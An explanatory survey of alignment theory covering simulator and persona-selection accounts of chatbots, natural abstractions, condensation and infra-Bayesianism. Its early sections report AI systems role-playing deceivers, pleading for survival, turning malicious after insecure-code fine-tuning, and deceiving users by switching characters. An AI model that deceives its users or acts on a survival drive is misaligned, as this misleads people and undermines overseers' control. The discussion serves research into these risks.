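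Shanahan and colleagues explain the theory with the game of 20 questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only has to produce answers that fit the earlier ones, so many objects remain possible at any point. If the person gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, a conversation leaves a range of characters possible, which Shanahan and colleagues call a superposition of simulacra. They note that a chatbot could avoid this by recording an object in a hidden monologue. Many current models can now do this because they write out their reasoning before they answer, so the example works less well for them.

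The paper also uses role-play to distinguish three kinds of false statement. If a chatbot is making things up, its answer will vary a lot each time it is regenerated. If it is playing an honest character but the network holds outdated information, the answer will stay much the same. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions. If the chatbot is playing a deceiver, the answer may again be stable within one conversation but change with what the listener knows. A chatbot playing a crooked car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age, so someone who played both buyers could detect the deception.

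According to simulator theory, a language model has no true self behind the roles it plays, so a chatbot that pleads for its life isn't expressing the model's own wish to survive. Shanahan and colleagues found little reassurance in this, because if a chatbot can send email or move money, a role-played instinct for survival can do as much harm as a real one.

### A character with gaps

Most people only ever use an assistant, which developers make by fine-tuning a base model to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that this description leaves most of the assistant's character blank, so the model has to fill in the rest, partly from what people have written about how language models behave. In a reply to readers of *the void*, nostalgebraist used janus's terms, calling the language model a simulator and the assistant a simulacrum. "Simulators" had already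 drawn on nostalgebraist's work, quoting complaints about how OpenAI evaluated GPT-3.

If the character is a blank that the model fills in, stories about treacherous AI could influence how it does so. One reader of *the void* explained how this could happen even though fine-tuning penalises bad behaviour. Many characters, including some deceptive ones, would behave well throughout fine-tuning, and the training texts may affect which one the model ends up with. This is a version of deceptive alignment in which the deception comes from a character the model learned from text rather than from an objective that emerged in training.

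nostalgebraist's remedy was for developers to write the character properly. They should decide who they want it to be, describe that person in detail and be honest with it about what it is. They should not teach it to think of itself as a next-token predictor, because that describes the model and not the character.

### What if training goes beyond prediction?

Reinforcement learning weakens the original argument because it rewards a model for the consequences of its own output. Janus listed the effect of such training as an open question. The *preface to simulacra and simulation*, which introduces a selection of janus's work, applies the word "simulator" to models trained only to predict text, like GPT-3. Shanahan and colleagues also focused on base models and warned that after reinforcement learning the distinction between simulator and simulacrum "may start to break down", though they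 thought role-play would remain a useful description.

One can instead argue that later training mostly selects a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) made this case for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in *The Persona Selection Model*. They did not present the idea as new, and cited janus, Shanahan and colleagues, and nostalgebraist, among others. In the paper's formal version, predictive training gives the model a distribution over characters, or "personas", and each later training example is evidence about the persona called the Assistant. Training the model to answer x with y raises the probability of every version of the Assistant that would have answered that way. The arithmetic is the same as for the prankster, but the change lasts beyond one conversation.

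Marks and colleagues use this to explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Someone who slips security holes into a program unasked is more likely than most people to be malicious. A commenter objected that the theory could just as easily have explained the opposite result, because most insecure code is written by careless programmers. A co-author replied that the security holes in this code looked deliberate, and that he would not have counted the opposite result as support for the theory. Still, the explanation depends on a judgement about who writes such code, which is easy to adjust once the result is known. Surprising predictions made in advance, which the commenter asked for, would be better evidence.

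Two direct tests of whether a fine-tuned model is still a predictor gave conflicting results. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. In the other test, the prompt was a user's message proposing a coin flip, with a task Claude prefers for heads and a harmful one for tails, and it broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%. Pure prediction gives no reason to expect a coin to land the way the Assistant would like, especially when the model is completing the user's message rather than the Assistant's.

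Marks and colleagues concluded that it is too strong to say fine-tuning only gives a predictor new evidence, but they are unsure what else it adds. On one view, the Assistant's traits leak into other text, and all the goals still belong to characters. On the opposite view, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. People often picture such a model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask.

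They also describe a case in between. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob is telling the truth and Alice is never asked, but the system as a whole still deceives its users. Someone who studied only the characters' honesty would miss this deception.

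More reinforcement learning could make such mechanisms more important. Programs that learned Go from scratch became superhuman without human characters to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona. One commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* expected the line between the Assistant and the model to blur as reinforcement learning grows. Marks and colleagues had not found the theory less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training, but thought it might become less useful later. In April 2026, nostalgebraist reported that assistant personas seemed increasingly incoherent. Both reports are impressions, not measurements, and they may concern different models.

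## What is the natural abstraction hypothesis, and what has been proved?

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learning systems, including people and neural networks, come to summarise the world in the same ways. He thinks something inside a language model probably matches what people mean by "tree", though the model's ability to play a botanist convincingly doesn't prove it. An abstraction, in this sense, is a summary that leaves out most of the detail about a thing and keeps what helps to predict other things. An engineer can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and track only voltages, or ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a logical circuit, and still predict what a program will do.

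### Three claims

Three researchers who reviewed the work in 2023 separated its claims. One is that small summaries of the world are possible at all, which is fairly uncontroversial, since a chip behaves like a logical circuit nearly all the time.

Another claim, the universality hypothesis, is that most learning systems find the same summaries. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to know the position of each of the cat's hairs, because the effects of a hair's movement are lost in noise before they reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction do matter to the mouse, and would also matter to a dog or a robot in the same room. On this view, different systems may track different things, but the summaries they use come from a common set, and any sufficiently general learner could learn any of them. For example, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but can form one after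 seeing it a few times.

The remaining claim is about how to describe these shared abstractions mathematically. Wentworth proposed that natural abstractions consist of redundant information, which an observer could recover from many different parts of a system. For example, an observer could work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it. Information about how a single atom jiggles isn't redundant, because it can't be recovered from distant atoms.

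The world could allow many equally good small summaries, in which case learners might not agree on one. Learners could also agree for reasons unrelated to redundancy. Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't necessarily support the others.

One argument for universality comes from how people learn words. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. Someone who considered every possible rule for sorting them into dogs and non-dogs would need a label for every image to find the right one. But people usually work out what "dog" means from one to five examples, so they must already have a short list of things the word could mean, and the speaker must have a similar list. This is good evidence that people share abstractions, but weaker evidence that AI systems share them too, because people also have the same kind of brain and AI systems don't.

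### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's telephone theorem takes its name from the game in which players whisper a message along a line. Each player hears only the previous one, so a player can lose information about the original message but can't regain it. If X_0 is the original message, X_t is what player t hears, and I is the amount of information one gives about the other, then

I(X_0; X_t) ≥ I(X_0; X_{t+1}) ≥ 0

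The amount of information can't go below zero, so it can't keep falling by large steps and has to level off. Far enough down the line, whatever information remains passes from one player to the next almost perfectly. For example, the energy of a gas in a sealed, insulated box stays constant, while collisions soon scramble almost everything else about the molecules.

The theorem doesn't show that only a small summary of the message survives. If every player repeated the message perfectly, all of it would survive and the theorem would still hold. Wentworth sometimes wrote as though the theorem established small summaries, and he conceded to the 2023 reviewers that he had claimed too much. The theorem also describes the limit of an infinitely long line, whereas most useful abstractions stop mattering at some distance. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone beside the machine but not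 to anyone in another galaxy.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, developed a more exact version of the idea that doesn't need a chain and tolerates small errors. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose a system has parts X_1 to X_n. A latent Λ is a natural latent over those parts if it meets two conditions:

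Mediation: P(X_1, …, X_n | Λ) = P(X_1 | Λ) × … × P(X_n | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X_i) ≤ ε for every part i

Mediation means that once Λ is known, learning about one part gives no further information about the others. Λ therefore includes everything the parts have in common. In the redundancy condition, H(Λ | X_i) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing part i alone, and ε is a small error. Each part is enough to work out Λ almost exactly, so Λ includes almost nothing found in only one part. Mediation can also hold approximately, with a similar small error.

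Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times and divides the results into ten batches of 100. A person who doesn't know the coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, can use one batch to predict another, since 70 heads in the first makes about 70 likely in the second. A person who already knows that the bias is 70% learns nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also roughly satisfies redundancy, because the share of heads in any one batch is usually within about five percentage points of the bias.

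A batch can't reveal the bias to many decimal places, so Λ has to be a rounded version of it. But if Λ is rounded too much, it no longer mediates between the batches. Suppose Λ records only whether the bias is above 50%, which almost any batch would reveal. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, someone who knew only that the coin favoured heads would expect 75 heads per batch. After seeing a batch with 90 heads, they should expect about 89 in the next, so one batch still helps predict another even when Λ is known.

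The size of the parts also matters. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, so a handful of single flips has no good natural latent. The error bound that Wentworth and Lorell prove also grows with the number of parts, so dividing the 1,000 flips into two batches of 500 would probably give a tighter bound than ten batches of 100.

### Translation between two agents

Two agents can make identical predictions and still use quite different concepts to make them. Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent, Alice, can be certain that her latent has a translation into the concepts of another agent, Bob. They made three assumptions:

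- Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, X_1 and X_2.
- They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in those parts.
- Each agent's latent satisfies mediation, so it fully explains how the two parts are related.

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other.

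An earlier forum post, also called *Natural latents*, gives the intuition for why a natural latent is enough. Bob's latent is like a pipe that carries all the information shared between X_1 and X_2. Alice's latent is present in both X_1 and X_2, so it must have gone through the pipe, and anyone who knows Bob's latent can work out Alice's.

Bob could use X_1 as his latent. Mediation would then hold trivially, because someone who knows X_1 learns nothing about X_2 by looking at X_1 again. He could also use X_2. Alice's guarantee has to cover both cases, so each part alone must determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

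The results degrade gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who saw only the second batch would have, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her note (a fair coin flip has 1 bit), mostly because of coins with a bias close to 50%. The theorem guarantees that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

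This theorem gives conditions under which translation is possible, but it proves much less than the natural abstraction hypothesis claims. Many systems have no natural latent. Where one exists, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but the translation may be impossible to compute in practice, like recovering a text from its hash. The theorem also doesn't show that learning systems will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they will, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that captures everything the parts share, and a system with limited capacity should tend to use it. Proving this would require showing what a system can learn from limited data and computation.

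### What the theory is for

Wentworth hopes to use the theory to find concepts inside AI systems. Researchers can observe that a set of activations responds to photographs of trees, but it may be responding to something that usually accompanies trees, such as sky between branches. A mathematical description of the concepts a network is likely to have would narrow down what the activations could represent.

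The next step would be to use such a concept as a goal. People value things like music and their families, not arrangements of particles, so a goal for an AI needs to refer to high-level things in terms the system also uses. If a network searches for plans, as in the mesa-optimization framework, researchers might find its concept of what people want and make that the target of the search. This idea is usually called "retargeting the search". It depends on the network having a search procedure that researchers can identify, and they still have no agreed test for one.

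One reader raised the further difficulty that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "looks good but is actually bad" may be one too. A network could have both concepts, and researchers who found one would have to check that it was the right one. This is less of a problem for a concept like "diamond", which has a clear physical definition.

### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell treat convergence as largely established and try to explain it. They cite the many human-interpretable features found in neural networks and the success of merging separate models into one. Merging is weak evidence when the models are fine-tuned from the same base model, because they started with the same concepts. Some results are evidence against convergence. When researchers trained small networks repeatedly on the same mathematical task, the networks learned different representations, even with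 the same architecture and the same data in the same order.

Wentworth and Lorell also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, is that images and text are projections of one underlying reality, and that models represent that reality more similarly as they grow and improve, whatever their architecture or type of data. To compare an image model with a language model, researchers can give the first pictures and the second captions for those pictures. They can then measure similarity locally, by counting how often an item has the same nearest neighbours in both models, or globally, by comparing all the distances or similarities among the items.

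Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly paired inputs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), most of the upward trend in global measures then disappeared, but the trend in local measures remained. As models get larger, their representations become more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

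This still gives the natural abstraction hypothesis some support. If two models both place a spaniel among other dogs, they group things in the same way, which seems closer to sharing a concept than agreement on exact distances would be. But the choice of measure matters a great deal. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that what two models share depends on which criteria of similarity they meet, and that the training procedure affects which criteria they meet reliably. In a linear autoencoder, a simple type of network, the training procedure determines whether distances agree from one training run to the next.

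*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were most alike in how they processed their inputs, and much less alike in the later computation that produced their answers. They were also more alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks with random parameters scored 0.864 on CKA, a global measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Some of the similarity therefore comes from the architecture rather than from anything the models learned about the world. However, CKA is one of the measures whose trends largely vanished under Gröger and colleagues' correction, so comparing the two scores may not be fair.

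Even if two models have genuinely similar representations, they might not share a concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the measured similarity may partly reflect chance correlations, and that researchers should look at how a model uses a representation in a task.

None of these studies tested for mediation and redundancy, so they bear on universality but not on Wentworth's mathematical account of it. In 2022, he reported that he had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, and had basically failed. A "local" version worked well in a network that generates images. He had not written up either experiment. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* has since described a way to compute an approximate natural latent that is never much worse than the best available. A poor result from this method would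 therefore rule out a much better natural latent over the same parts.

The universality hypothesis is also hard to refute because it covers "most" learning systems without specifying which. A defender can treat any two systems that fail to share an abstraction as exceptions.

### Does the observer choose the abstractions?

Every version of the theory starts with a system already divided into parts, and critics object that the division may determine the result. For example, suppose two particles on a line are either both near +1 or both near −1. You can tell which from either particle's position, so the information is redundant. A physicist could equally describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The information is then no longer redundant, because you can tell which case holds from the centre of mass but not from the distance, which is close to zero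 in both.

Wentworth replied that, since causes act locally, the world has a strongly preferred division into small patches of space and time, rather than into variables that mix distant patches. One of his critics was not persuaded, because physicists find a centre of mass perfectly reasonable even though it combines distant things. The translation theorem can't settle this, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the parts.

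Even when a system is divided into local parts, redundancy depends on how large the parts are. No one could tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" isn't redundant across atoms, but it may be redundant across pieces of tissue large enough to contain DNA. Wentworth has accepted that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions, and that finding a better one is still an open problem.

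For categories of things, he argues instead that the exact choice of properties shouldn't matter much. Dogs, for example, form a cluster whether an observer compares their genomes, their faces or the sounds they make. A reader objected that someone who knows to look at fur and barking already has a good idea of what a dog is. The objection has some force, but less against an observer who starts with a wide range of properties and keeps only the clusters that appear under most of them.

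An observer's interests still affect which abstractions it learns. Wentworth compares this to choosing books from a shelf whose contents the environment determines. He applies the same idea to human conventions such as laws. People can change a law by changing how police and courts behave, but an alien studying those people can't change the law just by describing the data differently.

### Condensation

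Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is also meant to show when two agents will have matching concepts, but it deals with a whole system of concepts at once. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) using the example of an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, and the goal is to keep the total amount of text fetched as small as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If the notebook on each subject had its own chapter on these equations, the clerk would fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asked about both. Putting the chapter in a separate notebook with both tags avoids this repetition.

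The notebooks represent latent variables, and the cost is lowest when each piece of shared information has its own notebook. Eisenstat proved that any two systems of latent variables with close to the lowest possible cost approximately correspond to each other.

In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), Gillen and Chiang worked out how the two theories are related. Any natural latent can serve as the single shared notebook in a simple condensation, though this doubles the error. The agreement between two natural latents is then a special case of Eisenstat's result. Condensation also covers information that only some of the parts share, such as what two breeds of dog have in common but other breeds lack.

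Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather explain how agents come to share concepts without assuming this. So far the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect the difference, since it too picks out one correct set of latents when its conditions hold. Condensation also starts from variables the agents already agree on, which *Condensation and relevance* compares to scientific instrument readings, so the objection about the choice of parts applies to it as well.

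Neither theory yet covers much of what people have concepts for. A near-perfect condensation isn't always possible, and the theory accounts for the effort of fetching information but not of computing with it. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) gives an example with dice in which the conditions hold, but calls for less artificial ones. The version that gives a one-to-one match between concepts requires them to be well separated. A tree and one of its large branches may not be separate enough, because someone who hasn't seen the branch may not know the shape of the tree.

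## What problem is infra-Bayesianism meant to solve?

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe. Infra-Bayesianism starts from the earlier difficulty that an agent in a world larger than itself may be unable to get those probabilities right.

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of its environment, and a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a starting probability. As it makes observations, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted them best. If the prior gives the true hypothesis any nonzero probability, the learner's predictions eventually come close to the truth, at least for the course of action it is following. Many of the standard guarantees cover only this situation, which is called the realizable case.

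In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) gives an example of the non-realizable case, where the truth isn't among the learner's hypotheses. A learner assumes that coin flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed, unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). But the coin actually produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. However many flips it sees, at the end of each run the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't come up in the next run.

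A longer list could include this sequence, but no list a learner can use is likely to include the real world. The world contains the learner's own hardware and often other agents as complex as the learner. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that even two players of a simple game can run into this problem. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy is on a certain list. The strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on it, so if Alice adopts that strategy, Bob's assumption becomes false.

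One of Gelb's readers objected that a learner doesn't always need to simulate something to learn it. Suppose a learner faces one of two unknown functions. One gives the size of a network's largest fully connected group of points, and the other gives the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell which one it faces by asking about a single fully connected network of n points, since the answer will be n for the first and 1 for the second. Kosoy accepted the example but thought such cases were contrived. She found it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a learnable list of hypotheses that included an exact description of the universe.

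### Hypotheses that leave things out

Kosoy and Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proposed in 2020 that a hypothesis could describe only part of the world. One of their examples is a sequence whose even bits are always 0 and whose odd bits follow no known rule. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are 0. In some of these the odd bits are fair coin flips, and in others they come from a process too complex for any computer to reproduce.

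A Bayesian can also expect 0s in the even positions, but must say something about the odd bits too, and this can spoil the predictions. Suppose a Bayesian has two equally likely hypotheses:

- The even bits are always 0, and the odd bits are fair coin flips.
- Each even bit is 0 with probability 0.6, and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.99.

If the odd bits are all 1, each pair of bits has probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 × 0.99 ≈ 0.59 under the second. After 100 pairs, the second is about 30 million times as probable as the first. The Bayesian learner now gives the next even bit only a 60% chance of being 0, although every even bit so far has been 0. Adding a better hypothesis would fix this case, but the learner can't add one for every way the odd bits might behave.

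In infra-Bayesianism, the set of distributions must be closed and convex. Convex means that if two distributions are in the set, so is any weighted average of them. The agent values an action by its lowest expected reward over the set C and chooses the action for which this is highest:

a* = argmax_a min_{P ∈ C} E_P[r(a, y)]

This is the maximin rule, where y is the outcome and r(a, y) is the reward. A bet that the next even bit is 0 keeps its full value, because every distribution in the set gives that outcome the same probability. A bet on an odd bit is worth only what it pays when it loses.

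The agent can also have several such sets, C_1, C_2 and so on, with prior probabilities w_1, w_2 and so on. It then values an action a at Σ_i w_i min_{P ∈ C_i} E_P[r(a, y)]. It averages across the sets, where it has grounds for assigning probabilities, and assumes the worst case within each set, where it has none. Economists call uncertainty without such grounds Knightian uncertainty.

### A bet

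Suppose an agent knows only that an event has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet on the event pays 1 if it happens, and a bet against it pays 1 if it doesn't. The agent values each bet at its lowest possible expected payoff, so the first is worth 0.3 and the second is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If someone also offers a sure 0.45, the agent takes that instead.

A Bayesian has to settle on one probability. If it is 0.5, the Bayesian values each bet at 0.5 and turns down the sure payment of 0.45. Betting on the event then earns 0.15 less on average than the sure payment if the true probability is 0.3, and 0.15 more if it is 0.6. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the sure payment, giving up the possible gain to avoid the possible loss.

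This assumes the agent must pick one of the three options outright. If it could flip a fair coin to choose between the two bets, it would win half the time whatever the event's probability, and 0.5 is more than 0.45. Diffractor and Vanessa considered only deterministic policies in their first posts. They treated any coin as part of the environment, because it might be biased or another agent might predict it.

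Caution matters more when someone can exploit the agent's guesses. In a thought experiment Gelb describes, a powerful predictor called Omega asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob can refuse to bet, or he can bet and win $1.10 if he answers correctly and lose $1 if he doesn't. The bet looks slightly favourable, so he takes it. But Omega knows how Bob would answer and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would answer both correctly only a quarter of the time, so he loses 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10 = $0.475 per round on average.

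An infra-Bayesian agent that leaves open how Omega chooses will refuse to bet, because some way of choosing makes every bet a losing one. Bob could also avoid losing by giving enough probability to the hypothesis that Omega's choice depends on his answers. The example therefore counts against a Bayesian who has ruled out that hypothesis in advance, which is easy to do when the other agent is more complex than any hypothesis the Bayesian considers.

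### Updating on evidence

Ordinary conditioning removes the possibilities that an observation rules out and rescales the rest. When an agent reasons by worst cases, this can make it abandon a good plan. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has Knightian uncertainty about which:

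- In COPY, it gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Before the flip, the agent can see that it should say "tails" if the coin lands tails, since this helps in COPY and doesn't lower its reward in REVERSE HEADS. If it plans to say "heads" when the coin lands heads, its expected reward is 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it plans to say "tails" instead, the figures are 0.5 and 0.75, so the second plan has the better worst case.

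Now the coin lands heads. With ordinary conditioning, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by keeping track of the reward the agent would have expected from tails, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
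|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

In general, each member of the set becomes a pair (m, b). The first part, m, works like a probability distribution but need not add up to 1, and b is a fixed amount of reward. After an observation L, the pair changes as follows:

(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + the reward m gives to everything outside L)

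The agent then rescales the whole set. If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. Otherwise, unlike a Bayesian's beliefs, the agent's beliefs after an observation depend on its reward function and on what it would have done if it had observed something else.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a clear box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the closed box or both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the clear one. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both adds $1,000, but agents who take both usually find the closed box empty.

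Diffractor and Kosoy handle such cases with the "Nirvana trick". Each possible environment includes a fixed prediction of what the agent will do, and the agent gets infinite reward if it ever does something else. An agent that takes only the closed box gets $1 million if the prediction was right and infinite reward if it was wrong, so its worst case is $1 million. An agent that takes both boxes has a worst case of $1,000. The maximin rule therefore favours taking one box.

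They say this version of the trick can represent any problem in which the environment depends on the agent's policy, though some of the mathematics is ugly. A more elegant version, with a large finite reward, covers fewer problems. Diffractor later wrote that the trick, once a "weird hack", follows naturally from a better formulation. However, an agent that assumed the best case and expected terrible punishment for defying a prediction would make the same choice, so success on Newcomb's problem is not much evidence for worst-case reasoning in particular.

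In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner and tested it on a smaller version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the clear box and $10 at stake in the closed one. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and both boxes when it was less accurate. The researchers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tested how it chose but not whether it could learn.

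### What is new?

Much of this is older than AI alignment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a long line of models that replace exact probabilities with imprecise ones. As Kosoy and Pathak recount, the philosopher Isaac Levi called a closed convex set of distributions a credal set, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around such sets. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from axioms about preferences. Reinforcement learning researchers have long studied agents that prepare for the worst of several possible environments.

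Kosoy has said that the new part is the combination with reinforcement learning theory. Infra-Bayesianism deals with which sets of hypotheses agents that act repeatedly can learn and how much reward they lose while learning, and it applies the results to problems like Newcomb's.

### The learning-theoretic agenda in 2026

Kosoy's larger aim is a mathematical theory of agents that would let researchers prove an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. One candidate method is Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes as a hypothetical protocol for learning a user's values and acting on them. It rests on infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of infra-Bayesianism that gives the agent no special place in its model of the world. Under this extension, an agent can't assign negative value to any event, so it can't treat the creation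 of a suffering person as bad in itself. Kosoy called this the strongest objection to infra-Bayesian physicalism and said every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

Kosoy and Appel work at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), and Kosoy is also a PhD student at the Technion in Israel. An undated funding request, Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, puts the group's spending over the previous year at about $400,000, partly funded by the British research agency ARIA. The request sought money to hire a third researcher and raised nothing, though Vinayak Pathak's 2026 paper with Kosoy lists Pathak at CORAL. Besides work on several interacting agents, the request's two priorities are to explain how learners exploit the way the world is built from reusable parts and to develop a theory of agents that reason about their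 own thinking.

Most of the recent results concern bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms, after the levers of slot machines. In Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set, and an adversary picks the actual distribution from it each round. The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret over T rounds is

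R_T = T V* − E[total reward]

where V* is the average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. Kosoy showed that for a large class of these problems, regret need grow only like √T. Ignoring constants, this is a total loss of about 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. The standard is a modest one, since V* is only what the learner could guarantee and the adversary may often allow much more.

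Kosoy's proof did not guarantee that a computer could run the learner in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which it can. Their learner estimates which average outcomes are possible for each arm and plays the arm whose worst possible outcome is best. If the reward is lower than expected, the outcomes must lie outside the estimate, so the learner widens it. This can happen at most roughly log T times. Kosoy and Pathak had proved most of a weaker bound of T^(2/3), and the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The two researchers also proved that small changes to the problem, such as a different shape for the set of outcomes, make it NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

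This research now appears at specialist conferences. At the Conference on Learning Theory, Appel and Kosoy published a 2025 paper that extends the regret bounds beyond bandits, and Kosoy presented "Ambiguous Online Learning" in 2026. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety listed only Kosoy, Diffractor and Gergely Szücs under the agenda. The 2026 reinforcement learning paper has fifteen authors, none of them on that list.

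### Is the agent too cautious?

Many readers first object that planning for the worst case is a bad way to make decisions. One pointed out that he might have a stroke in the next few seconds but doesn't plan around that. Kosoy replied that the agent still has a prior over many hypotheses and can learn one that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. Diffractor added that if a disaster would be equally bad whatever the agent did, it doesn't affect which action looks best.

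These replies don't help when the agent has Knightian uncertainty about a danger that its actions do affect. Aryal and colleagues tested such a case with two arms, one of which gave a reward of 1 more often than the other. In risky worlds, that arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always took the action with the highest expected reward.

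| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better only when the Bayesian's prior badly underestimated the chance of a risky world, and its caution reduced its reward when most worlds were safe. Playing the higher-reward arm loses about 9.6 per round in a risky world, while avoiding it loses 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian that gave risky worlds more than about a 4% chance would therefore also avoid that arm once it had identified it.

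Maximin is also only one way to act without a full set of probabilities. One reader saw nothing in the theory that required it and wondered whether other rules would work as well. Kosoy answered that she wants guarantees of a kind that best-case reasoning doesn't provide. If the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, and the hypotheses are learnable, an agent that plans for the worst case will eventually get at least the reward that hypothesis guarantees.

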